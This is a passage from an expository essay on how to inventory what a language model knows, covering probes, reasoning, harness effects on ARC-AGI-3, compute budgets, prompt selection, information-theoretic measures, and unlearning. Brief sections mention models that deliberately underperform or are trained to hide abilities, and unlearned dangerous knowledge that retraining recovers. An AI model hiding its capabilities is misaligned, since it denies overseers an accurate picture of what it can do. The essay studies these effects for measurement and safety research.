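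K depends on the scoring method, and the study compares two kinds. External methods use only the probabilities that the model outputs, such as the probability of generating the answer, or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a probe that reads the model's activations while it processes a question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions. (Whether a trained probe finds knowledge or adds it is a matter for the next section.)

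One of their real cases shows how much the methods' results can differ. They asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The two correct and four incorrect answers formed eight pairs. Scoring by the probability of each answer put three of the eight in the right order, asking the model whether each answer was true put five in the right order, and the probe got all eight. Gemma's K for this fact is therefore 0.375, 0.625 or 1, depending on the method.

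Across all three models and four kinds of question, the probe gave a higher average K than any external method. The average relative gap was 40%, which is the size of a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models differ widely in how much of this knowledge appears in their outputs.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never generated it. The figure is 7.2% if we count only cases where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.003 would turn up at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95% of the time, so an answer that never turned up is probably rarer than that, but the model might still produce it in 100,000 attempts.

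These results come from fairly small models and one wording per question, even though the definition averages over wordings. The researchers did not optimize the prompt, and they note that a carefully written instruction might have produced significantly better answers. Some of the hidden facts may therefore be hidden only under that prompt. K also depends on which wrong answers are compared. If the only candidates for the bus had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all the methods would have ranked them similarly.

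Whether the model has to produce the correct answer or a probe only has to pick it from a set of candidates changes which facts an inventory lists, as well as how many. If we count a question as known when the model's most common answer is right, the inventory covers 22% of the questions. If one right answer is enough, it covers 44%. If we count a question when the probe ranks a correct answer first among candidates that always include one, it covers 32%. Some of that 32% falls outside the 44%, because it includes questions for which the model never produced a correct answer.

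### Reasoning before answering

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps with a long calculation, which takes many steps, but a question such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" seems to involve no steps beyond recalling the name.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall* on three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which required only one fact, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. All three models did better with reasoning, whether they had one attempt or many. The gap often widened as the number of attempts grew, and in one case reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions a model got right at least once. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed, because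 repeated attempts without reasoning would eventually have found the same answers.

Part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on its content. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, and on the other from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less. They attribute the gain to the further computation the model does as it processes the extra tokens, whatever those tokens are. But more filler didn't always help more, and no amount matched the full benefit of real reasoning over repeated attempts.

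The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts. For the question about Nepal, the model's reasoning listed the kings in order. The researchers took such facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the others into a prompt with reasoning switched off. The model named the tenth king correctly when the prompt listed the first nine, but answered wrongly when given filler of similar length. Across all the questions, lists of facts also did considerably better than filler.

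When the model recalls something false while reasoning, it is more likely to get the final answer wrong. On one set of questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right 71% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 32% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

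*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found a similar effect on trivia and search questions. Preventing three open models from reasoning lowered their scores by 6.9 percentage points on average. A 20-billion-parameter model fell from 60% to 45% on trivia, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost only about one point. With reasoning already on, adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores slightly. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 90.8% to 91.5% on trivia, which means that even a strong model's default answers do not show everything it knows.

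*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether reasoning recalls stored facts or works out new ones. In the paper's terms, a model "encodes" a fact if it can complete a statement of the fact or answer a question about it, without reasoning, when the prompt contains the article's text up to that point. More than half of its gradable answers must be right on at least one of these two tasks. The model "knows" the fact if it passes the same threshold on all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For instance, it has to name the club where Oasis played their first gig, and the band that played its first gig at that club.

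GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models trained specifically to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but did not otherwise know, and at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. This suggests that reasoning on such questions mostly helps models recall what they have stored. A model might also miss a stored fact on both encoding tasks and then recall it with reasoning.

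The case for counting elicited answers as knowledge is stronger when the model reaches them by reasoning. The model produced the related facts itself, and "Let me think." contains no information about anyone's birthplace. Since the tester gave the model only more time, it is harder to argue that the answer came from outside the model.

Examples in the prompt had less effect in *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used the OLMo 2 models because their training data is public. Five worked examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on facts from its web training data from 70% to 76%, but made almost no difference to the 32-billion-parameter model. Ye, Kim and colleagues conclude that examples help only with facts a model has already encoded. Their figures don't clearly support this, since the smaller model also gained two to four points on events that happened after its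 training data ended.

### Memory and tools

Scaffolds can have much larger effects. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. It scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. (Researchers often call a scaffold used for testing a harness.)

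With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
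|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scaffold mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The model did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The second scaffold contained no information about the games and preserved only the model's own earlier work. Although one could credit the scaffold with part of the result, it seems more natural to say that the Standard harness hid some of what the model could do by making it start again from its notes. ARC Prize now publishes both results, treating one as a comparison of models under the same minimal conditions and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

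ARC Prize tried a third scaffold that let the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would move. ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together, which is fair, although the model wrote the tools. An inventory of Astra's skills could list "solves mazes with moving guards" or "writes programs that solve mazes with moving guards", and only the second requires a place to run the code.

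Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported much the same effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning and could condense the conversation. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra support its finding.

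Comparing models' scores can be meaningless if the harness is left out. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

### Budgets

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a case in which the budget changed the result. The test has 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

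Of the five models that Epoch AI first tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It solved two problems. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets and different scaffolds. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
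| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, so the original $300 limit would have stopped those attempts before they finished. More attempts under that limit might therefore not have solved these three problems.

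Because the budgets, scaffolds and numbers of attempts varied between problems, Epoch AI does not count the extra solutions towards Astra's score, which remains two out of 68, or 3%. This is the right policy for a benchmark, but Astra can solve the other three problems, since Epoch AI has its proofs. The failures are weaker evidence of what Astra cannot solve. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at the remaining problems, typically two to five each, and none succeeded. A model that can solve a problem one time in three would still fail three times in a row 30% of the time.

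Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also combines the effects of money and tools. The model had no internet access, but it did have mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. The proofs were new, so the model had not memorized them, but its success depended on the library as well as its weights. Without the library and software, the same model might have solved fewer problems.

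### One standard prompt

Someone might reply that, because of all this variation, we should agree on a standard prompt, scaffold and budget, and define a model's knowledge as whatever it gets right under those conditions. We do this with other measurements. Water boils at different temperatures at different altitudes, but its boiling point is still meaningful because a table can state the pressure.

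A standard makes results repeatable and lets people compare models, which is why ARC Prize and Epoch AI both use one. But it is a mistake to treat what a model does under the standard as all that it knows. By that measure, adding "think step-by-step" to the standard prompt would slightly increase how much trivia GPT-5.2 knows without any change to its weights, and a refusal would count as ignorance.

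It is also hard to standardize a prompt across models. *Inside-Out* needed a different prompt for Gemma, because Gemma doesn't accept the separate system instructions used for the other two models, and putting everything into one message did not work well. Identical wording would have partly measured how well each model handled the format. Even with a fixed scaffold, evaluators must still choose settings such as reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, so more reasoning doesn't always give a fuller picture.

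### The best prompt

The opposite view is that a model knows whatever it answers correctly under the best possible prompt. A badly worded question then doesn't count against the model, and trying a new prompt can only add to the inventory.

Even if a rule excludes prompts that contain the answer, as the definition in *From Parameters to Prompts* does, the tester can still supply the answer by choosing the prompt. Suppose a model has learned nothing about Ruehl, and each new wording of the question makes it name a random year from 1801 to 1900. Someone who knows the right year is 1874 and tries 300 wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that produces it. The tester used the date to select that wording, even though the wording doesn't contain it. Specifying one year out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, and a choice among 128 prompts can carry 7 bits, which is enough to identify the year.

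With the same 300 wordings, the tester would probably also find one that makes the model answer 1878. The definition would then count the model as knowing the false date as well as the true one, and the tester could tell them apart only by already knowing the right answer. The definition also makes it impossible to show that a model doesn't know something, because nobody can try every prompt.

Ye, Kim and colleagues showed that changing a question's format can make a model appear to know more than it does. They collected questions about events after the models' training data ended, and kept only those that three models got wrong in all 11 open-ended attempts. When they offered a choice of answers, the largest model picked the right one about 44% of the time. It could not have learned about these events, but it could rule out implausible options or guess. If a best-prompt definition allowed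 multiple choice, the inventory would include many of these answers.

Testers can avoid choosing the answer themselves by fixing the prompts before seeing any results and using the same kind of prompt for every fact. A wording that produces 1874 by luck would then be useless for the other 999 composers on the list. Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding takes this approach. The context is always the article's text up to the fact, there are only two tasks, and the model has to be right more than half the time. This is a best-prompt definition with two prompts to choose from, while their test for knowing requires success on every question in a set of four.

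Under these narrower rules, the lists differ less, but still by a lot. For GPT-5, one rule includes at least 95% of the 2,150 facts, while the other excludes at least a quarter of them when the model answers without reasoning.

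## Separating what the model knew from what was added

A tester can get a model to answer that Marta Ruehl was born in 1874 by putting the year in the prompt or the fine-tuning data. So if we count everything that some prompt, probe or training run can get out of a model as its knowledge, every model knows her birth year, and also "knows" any false year that someone trains into it. But if we count only answers to the bare question, we miss much of what the model learned, such as the stored facts that GPT-5 could not recall without reasoning.

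A rule against stating the answer in the prompt works fairly well for single facts, but not for skills. If a prompt includes an explanation of an invented card game, a model may then play it reasonably well. The prompt follows the rule because it doesn't contain the right card to play from a given hand, but the model still didn't know the game beforehand.

### What a prompt can make a transformer do

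Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which an operation called attention lets each token draw information from other tokens. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer with fixed weights can, with the right prompt, compute anything a computer program can.

Their proof describes a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. It has only a few instructions: move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the symbol on the tape, and stop. Every computer program has an equivalent for this machine. The prompt lists that program's instructions, followed by its input. The transformer carries them out one at a time and writes down each step, so it can work out what is on the tapes from its own text. Neither the prompt nor the weights can be a table of answers, because both are finite and a program can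 accept infinitely many inputs.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Qiu and colleagues designed the weights by hand instead of training them. They also assume exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens, and room for as many reasoning steps as the program needs. No commercial model meets these conditions exactly.

Other theorems use prompts made of numbers instead of words. Prefix-tuning trains lists of numbers that are placed before the input inside the network and need not correspond to any text. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that a suitable prefix can make a single attention head, one of many in a model, approximate any continuous function. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) reaches a similar result by constructing a special "meta-transformer". Hsu and Lai point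 out in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) that proofs like these rely on particular weights, which training is not guaranteed to find.

Hsu and Lai avoid this difficulty by using random weights. Their network has one attention layer and no training at all. To make it approximate a function f, they start from n inputs x₁, …, xₙ whose values y₁, …, yₙ are known. A standard statistical method estimates f at a new point x by averaging the known values, with the most weight on nearby points:

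f(x) ≈ Σ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The number h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai solve a set of equations for n prompt vectors that make the two averages nearly equal. A solution almost always exists when the model's weights are random, and the approximation improves as n grows. The result covers only numerical functions that vary fairly smoothly, and the prompt is again made of numbers.

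Since this network has learned nothing, all the information about f must come from the prompt. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues' transformer is like a computer with no software. It can play chess if someone loads a chess program, but chess doesn't belong on a list of what it knew beforehand. These theorems show that a successful prompt can exist for a network that has learned nothing about the task, so the existence of such a prompt is too weak a test of what a model knows. They don't show that an English prompt could make any particular commercial model do anything we like.

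### Allowing only a little training

An obvious remedy is to limit how much a treatment may add. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took this approach in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs. They wanted to describe a model that writes worse code than it could, so they had to say what it could do. They count a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent, and they give two conditions, either of which is enough:

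- Someone can get the model to perform the task by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its main training used, by editing the network directly, or by some other technique that draws on latent abilities and does not add new ones.
- The model can perform a second task that it could not perform without being able to do the first.

Limiting fine-tuning data to 0.001% of the training data is less strict than it looks. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, the limit would be 100 million tokens, or roughly 750 books of 100,000 words each. A model that had never come across chemistry could learn a good deal of it from 750 books, and a birth year takes only one sentence to teach. The test should therefore be whether the added data could contain the answers, not how small it is relative to the main training data. The definition's phrase about techniques that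 do not add new abilities doesn't help, because it assumes the distinction that the definition is supposed to draw.

The condition about a second task avoids added training but is hard to apply from outside the model. Suppose a model correctly says which of two composers was older. We might conclude that it knows both birth years, when it knows only that one was taught as a child by the other. To rule this out, we would need to know how the model reached its answer. A model might also use information internally without being able to state it, like Schwitzgebel's driver, who can steer into her driveway but can't say when she turns the wheel.

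Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so meeting either one is enough to include an item in the inventory, but failing both is not a reason to leave it out. Fine-tuning may fail, for example, only because the tester chose poor examples.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

Probes raise the same problem, since a probe can learn a task from its own training examples instead of finding the result in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They paired each real task, such as labeling parts of speech, with a control task that gives each word a random label, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus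 its accuracy on the control task.

The method adapts easily to facts. Imagine many sentences about each of 500 composers, and two probes that try to tell from a model's activations whether the composer was born before 1850. For the control task, we toss a coin for each composer and use the result as the label. We train the probes on some of the sentences and test them on other sentences about the same people. The results might look like this:

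| Probe | True labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Simple linear classifier | 87% | 56% | 31 points |

The large probe is more accurate, but it could have achieved most of its score by memorizing composers. The simple probe is barely able to memorize, so its 87% is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found much the same pattern with parts of speech. A linear probe and a small neural network did about equally well on the real labels, while the network did far better on the random ones. (The probe in *Inside-Out* learned from other questions than those in the test, which is another way to prevent memorization.)

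Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to this preference for simple probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that if we want to know how much information the activations contain, we should use the most accurate probe we can train, because a weaker one will underestimate the amount.

They also questioned whether that amount tells us anything about the model. In Claude Shannon's information theory, information is a reduction in uncertainty, however much computation it takes to use it. So a network that processes a sentence cannot add information about the sentence's parts of speech. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the network loses no information either, and the activations contain exactly as much as the sentence did. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues,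 2026) cites recent proofs that transformers do preserve their input in this way, at least if the activations are exact real numbers.

The same reasoning applies to facts. Ruehl's name determines her birth year, so in Shannon's sense the name contains all the information about the year. A probe that included a biographical dictionary could look up the year from the name without any help from the model. So we need to ask how easily information can be extracted from a model's activations, not just whether it is there.

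### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original as far as Shannon's theory is concerned, but it's useless to someone who can't break the code. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of methods of prediction that an observer is able to use:

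I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

Here X is what the observer sees, Y is what the observer has to predict, and f(Y | X) is the probability that a method f gives to the correct answer. The quantity −log₂ f(Y | X) is small when that probability is high, and H_V(Y | X) is its average under the best method in V. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same average when the observer sees nothing. Subtracting H_V(Y | X) from H_V(Y | ∅) gives the number of bits about Y that the observer can get from X.

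Suppose half of our composers were born before 1850. An observer who sees nothing can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit per composer. If the best linear probe gives the correct answer a probability of 90% every time, its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The activations then contain 0.85 bits of usable information for an observer limited to linear probes. We could run the same test on the composers' names before the model has processed them. If a linear probe gets only 0.1 bits from the names, the model's processing made the other 0.75 bits usable.

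Processing can never increase Shannon information, but it can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message increases what most people can learn from it. Usable information can therefore measure what a model's processing adds.

But the result depends on V, the set of methods allowed for extracting information, and the theory doesn't determine which V is right. If V contains only linear probes, we may miss facts that the model stores in a more complicated form. As we add more powerful methods, usable information approaches Shannon's measure, and we again can't separate what the model knew from what the probe added. We would therefore have to specify V for any inventory based on usable information. Such an inventory would also describe groups of facts better than individual ones, because the formula takes an average over many cases.

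### Counting the bits that a treatment supplies

All three approaches try to separate allowed treatments from forbidden ones. We can instead allow any treatment and record how much information it supplies. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do this to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost everything during its main training and that later training merely brings this out.

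They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ as the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches that level. They then define it again for programs that can use the model's weights θ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The difference I is the information that the model contains about the task. A program that solves school mathematics problems without a model would presumably be very long. With a model, the program might just load it, add a prompt and run it. The program's length includes the prompt and any training data or new weights it uses, but not standard software libraries.

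Nobody can compute the shortest program, but its length can't exceed that of any program that works. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs by adding examples to the prompt, by fine-tuning on a small dataset, and by training small sets of extra weights called adapters. They used the model itself to compress the text of prompts and training examples, so a passage the model could already predict takes few bits. This is sensible because such a passage adds little to what the model knew.

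On the school mathematics problems, three models that had finished the first stage of their main training scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The highest score obtained from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 was 67.6% after its main training and 1.1% with random weights. The theorems about prompting don't conflict with the 1.1% score, because they show that good prompts exist, not that the usual methods can find them.

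SmolLM3, however, which has about 3 billion weights, kept improving on the same problems until the program reached 50 billion bits. That is about 16 bits per weight, roughly enough to replace all the weights, so we can learn very little from its success about what was in the model before. But after the developers trained the models further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved SmolLM3 or the smaller Olmo3. That later training had included practice material for the same tests, which may account for part of the difference.

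*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights instead of program length. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a model's original performance and its performance after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits.

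A training run can also add less than the size of its data suggests, because some examples are redundant and others teach nothing that carries over to new cases. To allow for this, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, compare the model's predictions during training with its predictions at the end:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

ℓᵢ is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct answer for example i before training on it. L is the average of the same quantity for the fully trained model on new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is therefore the number of bits the model absorbed from its training data and could apply to new cases.

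Suppose we fine-tune a model on the birth years of 100 composers and test it on others. If the model had already stored the birth years of both groups and only needed to learn to reply with a year, encoding the first three answers might take 7, 7 and 6 bits. The remaining answers and those for the new composers would take almost none, so the EDL would be about 20 bits. If the model had never learned any of the years, every answer would take about 6.6 bits, including those for the new composers. The EDL would be close to zero even if the model had memorized all 100 years during fine-tuning, because one composer's birth year doesn't help predict another's. A low EDL is therefore evidence of elicitation only if the model also does well on the new cases.

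For skills, Donoway and colleagues expect a different pattern. When training elicits an existing skill, the EDL is small relative to the improvement, and the EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. When training teaches a new skill, the EDL is larger, and the EDL per example may rise before falling. They report that teaching a model multiplication in another notation beforehand reduced the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies the same measure to several families of models, also finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach much of its best performance.

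One example can have a large effect when a model can already produce the wanted answer. Donoway and colleagues point out that a reasonable answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can give all three, one example can be enough to indicate which is wanted.

Neither measure gives a natural cut-off. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a program length below which adaptation counts as superficial. They also can't measure I, the information in the model, because they would need to know how short a program could be without the model. EDL depends on the training method, so two laboratories could get different numbers for the same model and data. Donoway and colleagues also state that EDL does not measure knowledge in any philosophical sense.

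### A 20-bit hint and a 20,000-bit lesson

Counting bits can settle some cases even without a general cut-off. Suppose 1,000 composers were born between 1801 and 1900, and someone who knew nothing else about them would find every year equally likely. A full table of their birth years then takes 6,644 bits, at log₂ 100 bits for each birth year. A table that is right for only 900 of them still takes at least about 5,500 bits.

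Without any preparation, a model gets almost none of the years right. A tester then chooses one prompt from a fixed list of about a million, and with that prompt the model gets 900 right. Choosing among a million prompts supplies about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the prompt can account for at most 20 of the 5,500 bits, however well the tester chose it. Almost all the rest must have come from the model.

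We can check this by working out how well the tester could do by luck. Suppose the model has learned nothing about the composers and guesses afresh with each prompt. An average prompt would get about 10 of the years right, and the best of the million prompts would probably get about 28, far fewer than 900.

Now suppose that the same model gets 900 right only after fine-tuning on 20,000 bits of compressed text. That is three times what the whole table requires, so the text could have supplied every answer. But it might have consisted entirely of sample interviews with musicians that taught the model to answer questions about people. The number of bits only limits how much the text could have contained, so we can't conclude from it that the text supplied the answers.

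| | 20-bit hint | 20,000-bit lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers afterwards | 900 | 900 |
| Bits needed for that result | about 5,500 | about 5,500 |
| Most that the treatment could supply | 20 | all of them |
| Were the years in the model before? | Almost all of them | Can't tell from the count |

The same argument doesn't work for a single fact, because a 20-bit hint is more than enough to encode Ruehl's birth year. Someone compiling an inventory can use the hint to show that the model had stored most of the 1,000 years, but not that 1874 was one of them.

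To learn more from the 20,000-bit lesson, we'd have to look at what it contained. If it gave the birth years of 500 of the composers and the model then answered correctly for the other 500, the lesson would be a poor explanation for those answers.

### Relearning facts after unlearning

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports an experiment with this design. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular information, such as instructions for making weapons. If a model answers badly after unlearning, the information may be gone, or it may still be in the model but hard to get out.

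Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has removed that date, the resulting weights should not differ predictably from those we would have gotten had the founding year been 1949. This definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from more general knowledge.

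Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, chosen at random.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, and used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Three of their four sets of questions covered material the model learned in its main training: the years of twentieth-century events, a broad range of academic subjects, and potentially dangerous knowledge. One unlearning method trained the model to give the correct text a lower probability, another distorted its activations on the relevant topics, and a third trained it on wrong answers.

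After retraining, the unlearned model's accuracy on the tested facts was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

After the unlearning, the model was retrained on some of the suppressed facts and tested on others. Its correct answers could have come from the retraining data, from guessing or from knowledge still in the weights. The retraining data neither contained nor implied the tested facts, and guessing would give about 25% on questions with four options, so the tested facts must have survived in the weights. Retraining seems to have undone a general reluctance to answer. This also affected the tested facts because the same unlearning had suppressed both sets.

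The argument depends on the facts being independent. A model that has lost the year of a battle might still work it out roughly from what it retains about the war. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger's fourth set used invented people with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They also retrained a model that had never seen these people, using four-fifths of the birth years. It got at most 31.2% of the rest right, so the retraining revealed very little about the years left out.

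For these invented people, the model recovered most of its accuracy after the method that distorts activations, but less than 35% of it after the other two. Guessing alone would recover at least 25%, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts a model learns in fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to erase. If so, experiments that plant facts and then remove them make unlearning look more effective than it is.

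They also built a case where they knew the information was still there. They taught a model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half only. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them brought it back to 83% on the others. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) likewise trained models to hide abilities, to see how well different elicitation techniques could recover them.

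A failed recovery is harder to interpret than a successful one. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest, even though all of them were still in the weights. So the test, like the Codex definition, can show that an item belongs in an inventory, but not that it doesn't.

The retraining test is also difficult to use for skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, which doesn't divide neatly into independent parts. Even with facts, the tester has to check that the retraining data doesn't imply the answers, the way the obituary implied Ruehl's birth year.

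## Deciding whether what follows from known facts is also known

A short list of facts can have a long list of consequences. Suppose a model has stored the birth years of 1,000 composers and understands "older than". There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of composers, and the birth years determine who was older in all but the roughly 1% of pairs who share a year. There are 166,167,000 questions about which of three composers was born second.

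None of the answers adds any information, because anyone with a table of the 1,000 years could work them out. An inventory of the same model could therefore have 1,000 entries or more than 166 million, depending on whether its maker counts facts that the model can only derive.

### Knowing everything that follows

The closure of a set of facts is the set together with everything that follows from it. The simplest rule for derived facts is that knowledge is closed under logical consequence, so if someone knows p, and p entails q, she knows q. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* gives a counterexample. A complicated theorem of logic follows from anything a person knows, but she may never have grasped it.

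This rule is hard to keep out of formal theories of knowledge. In epistemic logic, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Kφ means that someone knows φ. The standard systems assume that she knows every theorem of the logic, and also that

K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)

Standard epistemic logic assumes that a person knows every logical theorem, and that if she knows both φ and φ → ψ, she also knows ψ. Suppose φ is the axioms of some branch of mathematics and ψ is any result that follows from them. Then φ → ψ is a theorem, so she knows it, and if she also knows the axioms, she knows ψ. Anyone who knows the axioms therefore knows every result that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* calls this the problem of logical omniscience.

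Hintikka himself wrote that we can't infer that someone who knows p also knows q just because q follows from p, since she "may fail to see that p entails q". He suggested that the logic describes what she could defend, given what she knows. If q follows from her knowledge, denying q is "indefensible", even if she doesn't know whether q is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics objected that calling her denial indefensible treats the denial as the problem, when the real cause is the limits of her reasoning.

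Full closure, which counts everything that follows from known facts as known, gives absurd results in an inventory. Any model that can recite the axioms of mathematics would count as having already known the answers to the five Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved in 2026, even if it couldn't do long division.

Counting everything that follows from a model's statements as known also works badly when those statements conflict. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Llama-3's statements about platypuses contradict one another in the test by Fierro and colleagues, so they imply that the Moon is made of cheese. A single contradiction in a model's answers would therefore put every sentence in the inventory.

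Even when a model's answers don't contradict each other, a conclusion that follows from them can be much less certain than any one of them. Suppose a model gives the birth years of 1,000 people, and each answer independently has a 99% chance of being right. We might say that the model knows each birth year. But the statement that all 1,000 are right follows from those answers, and its probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

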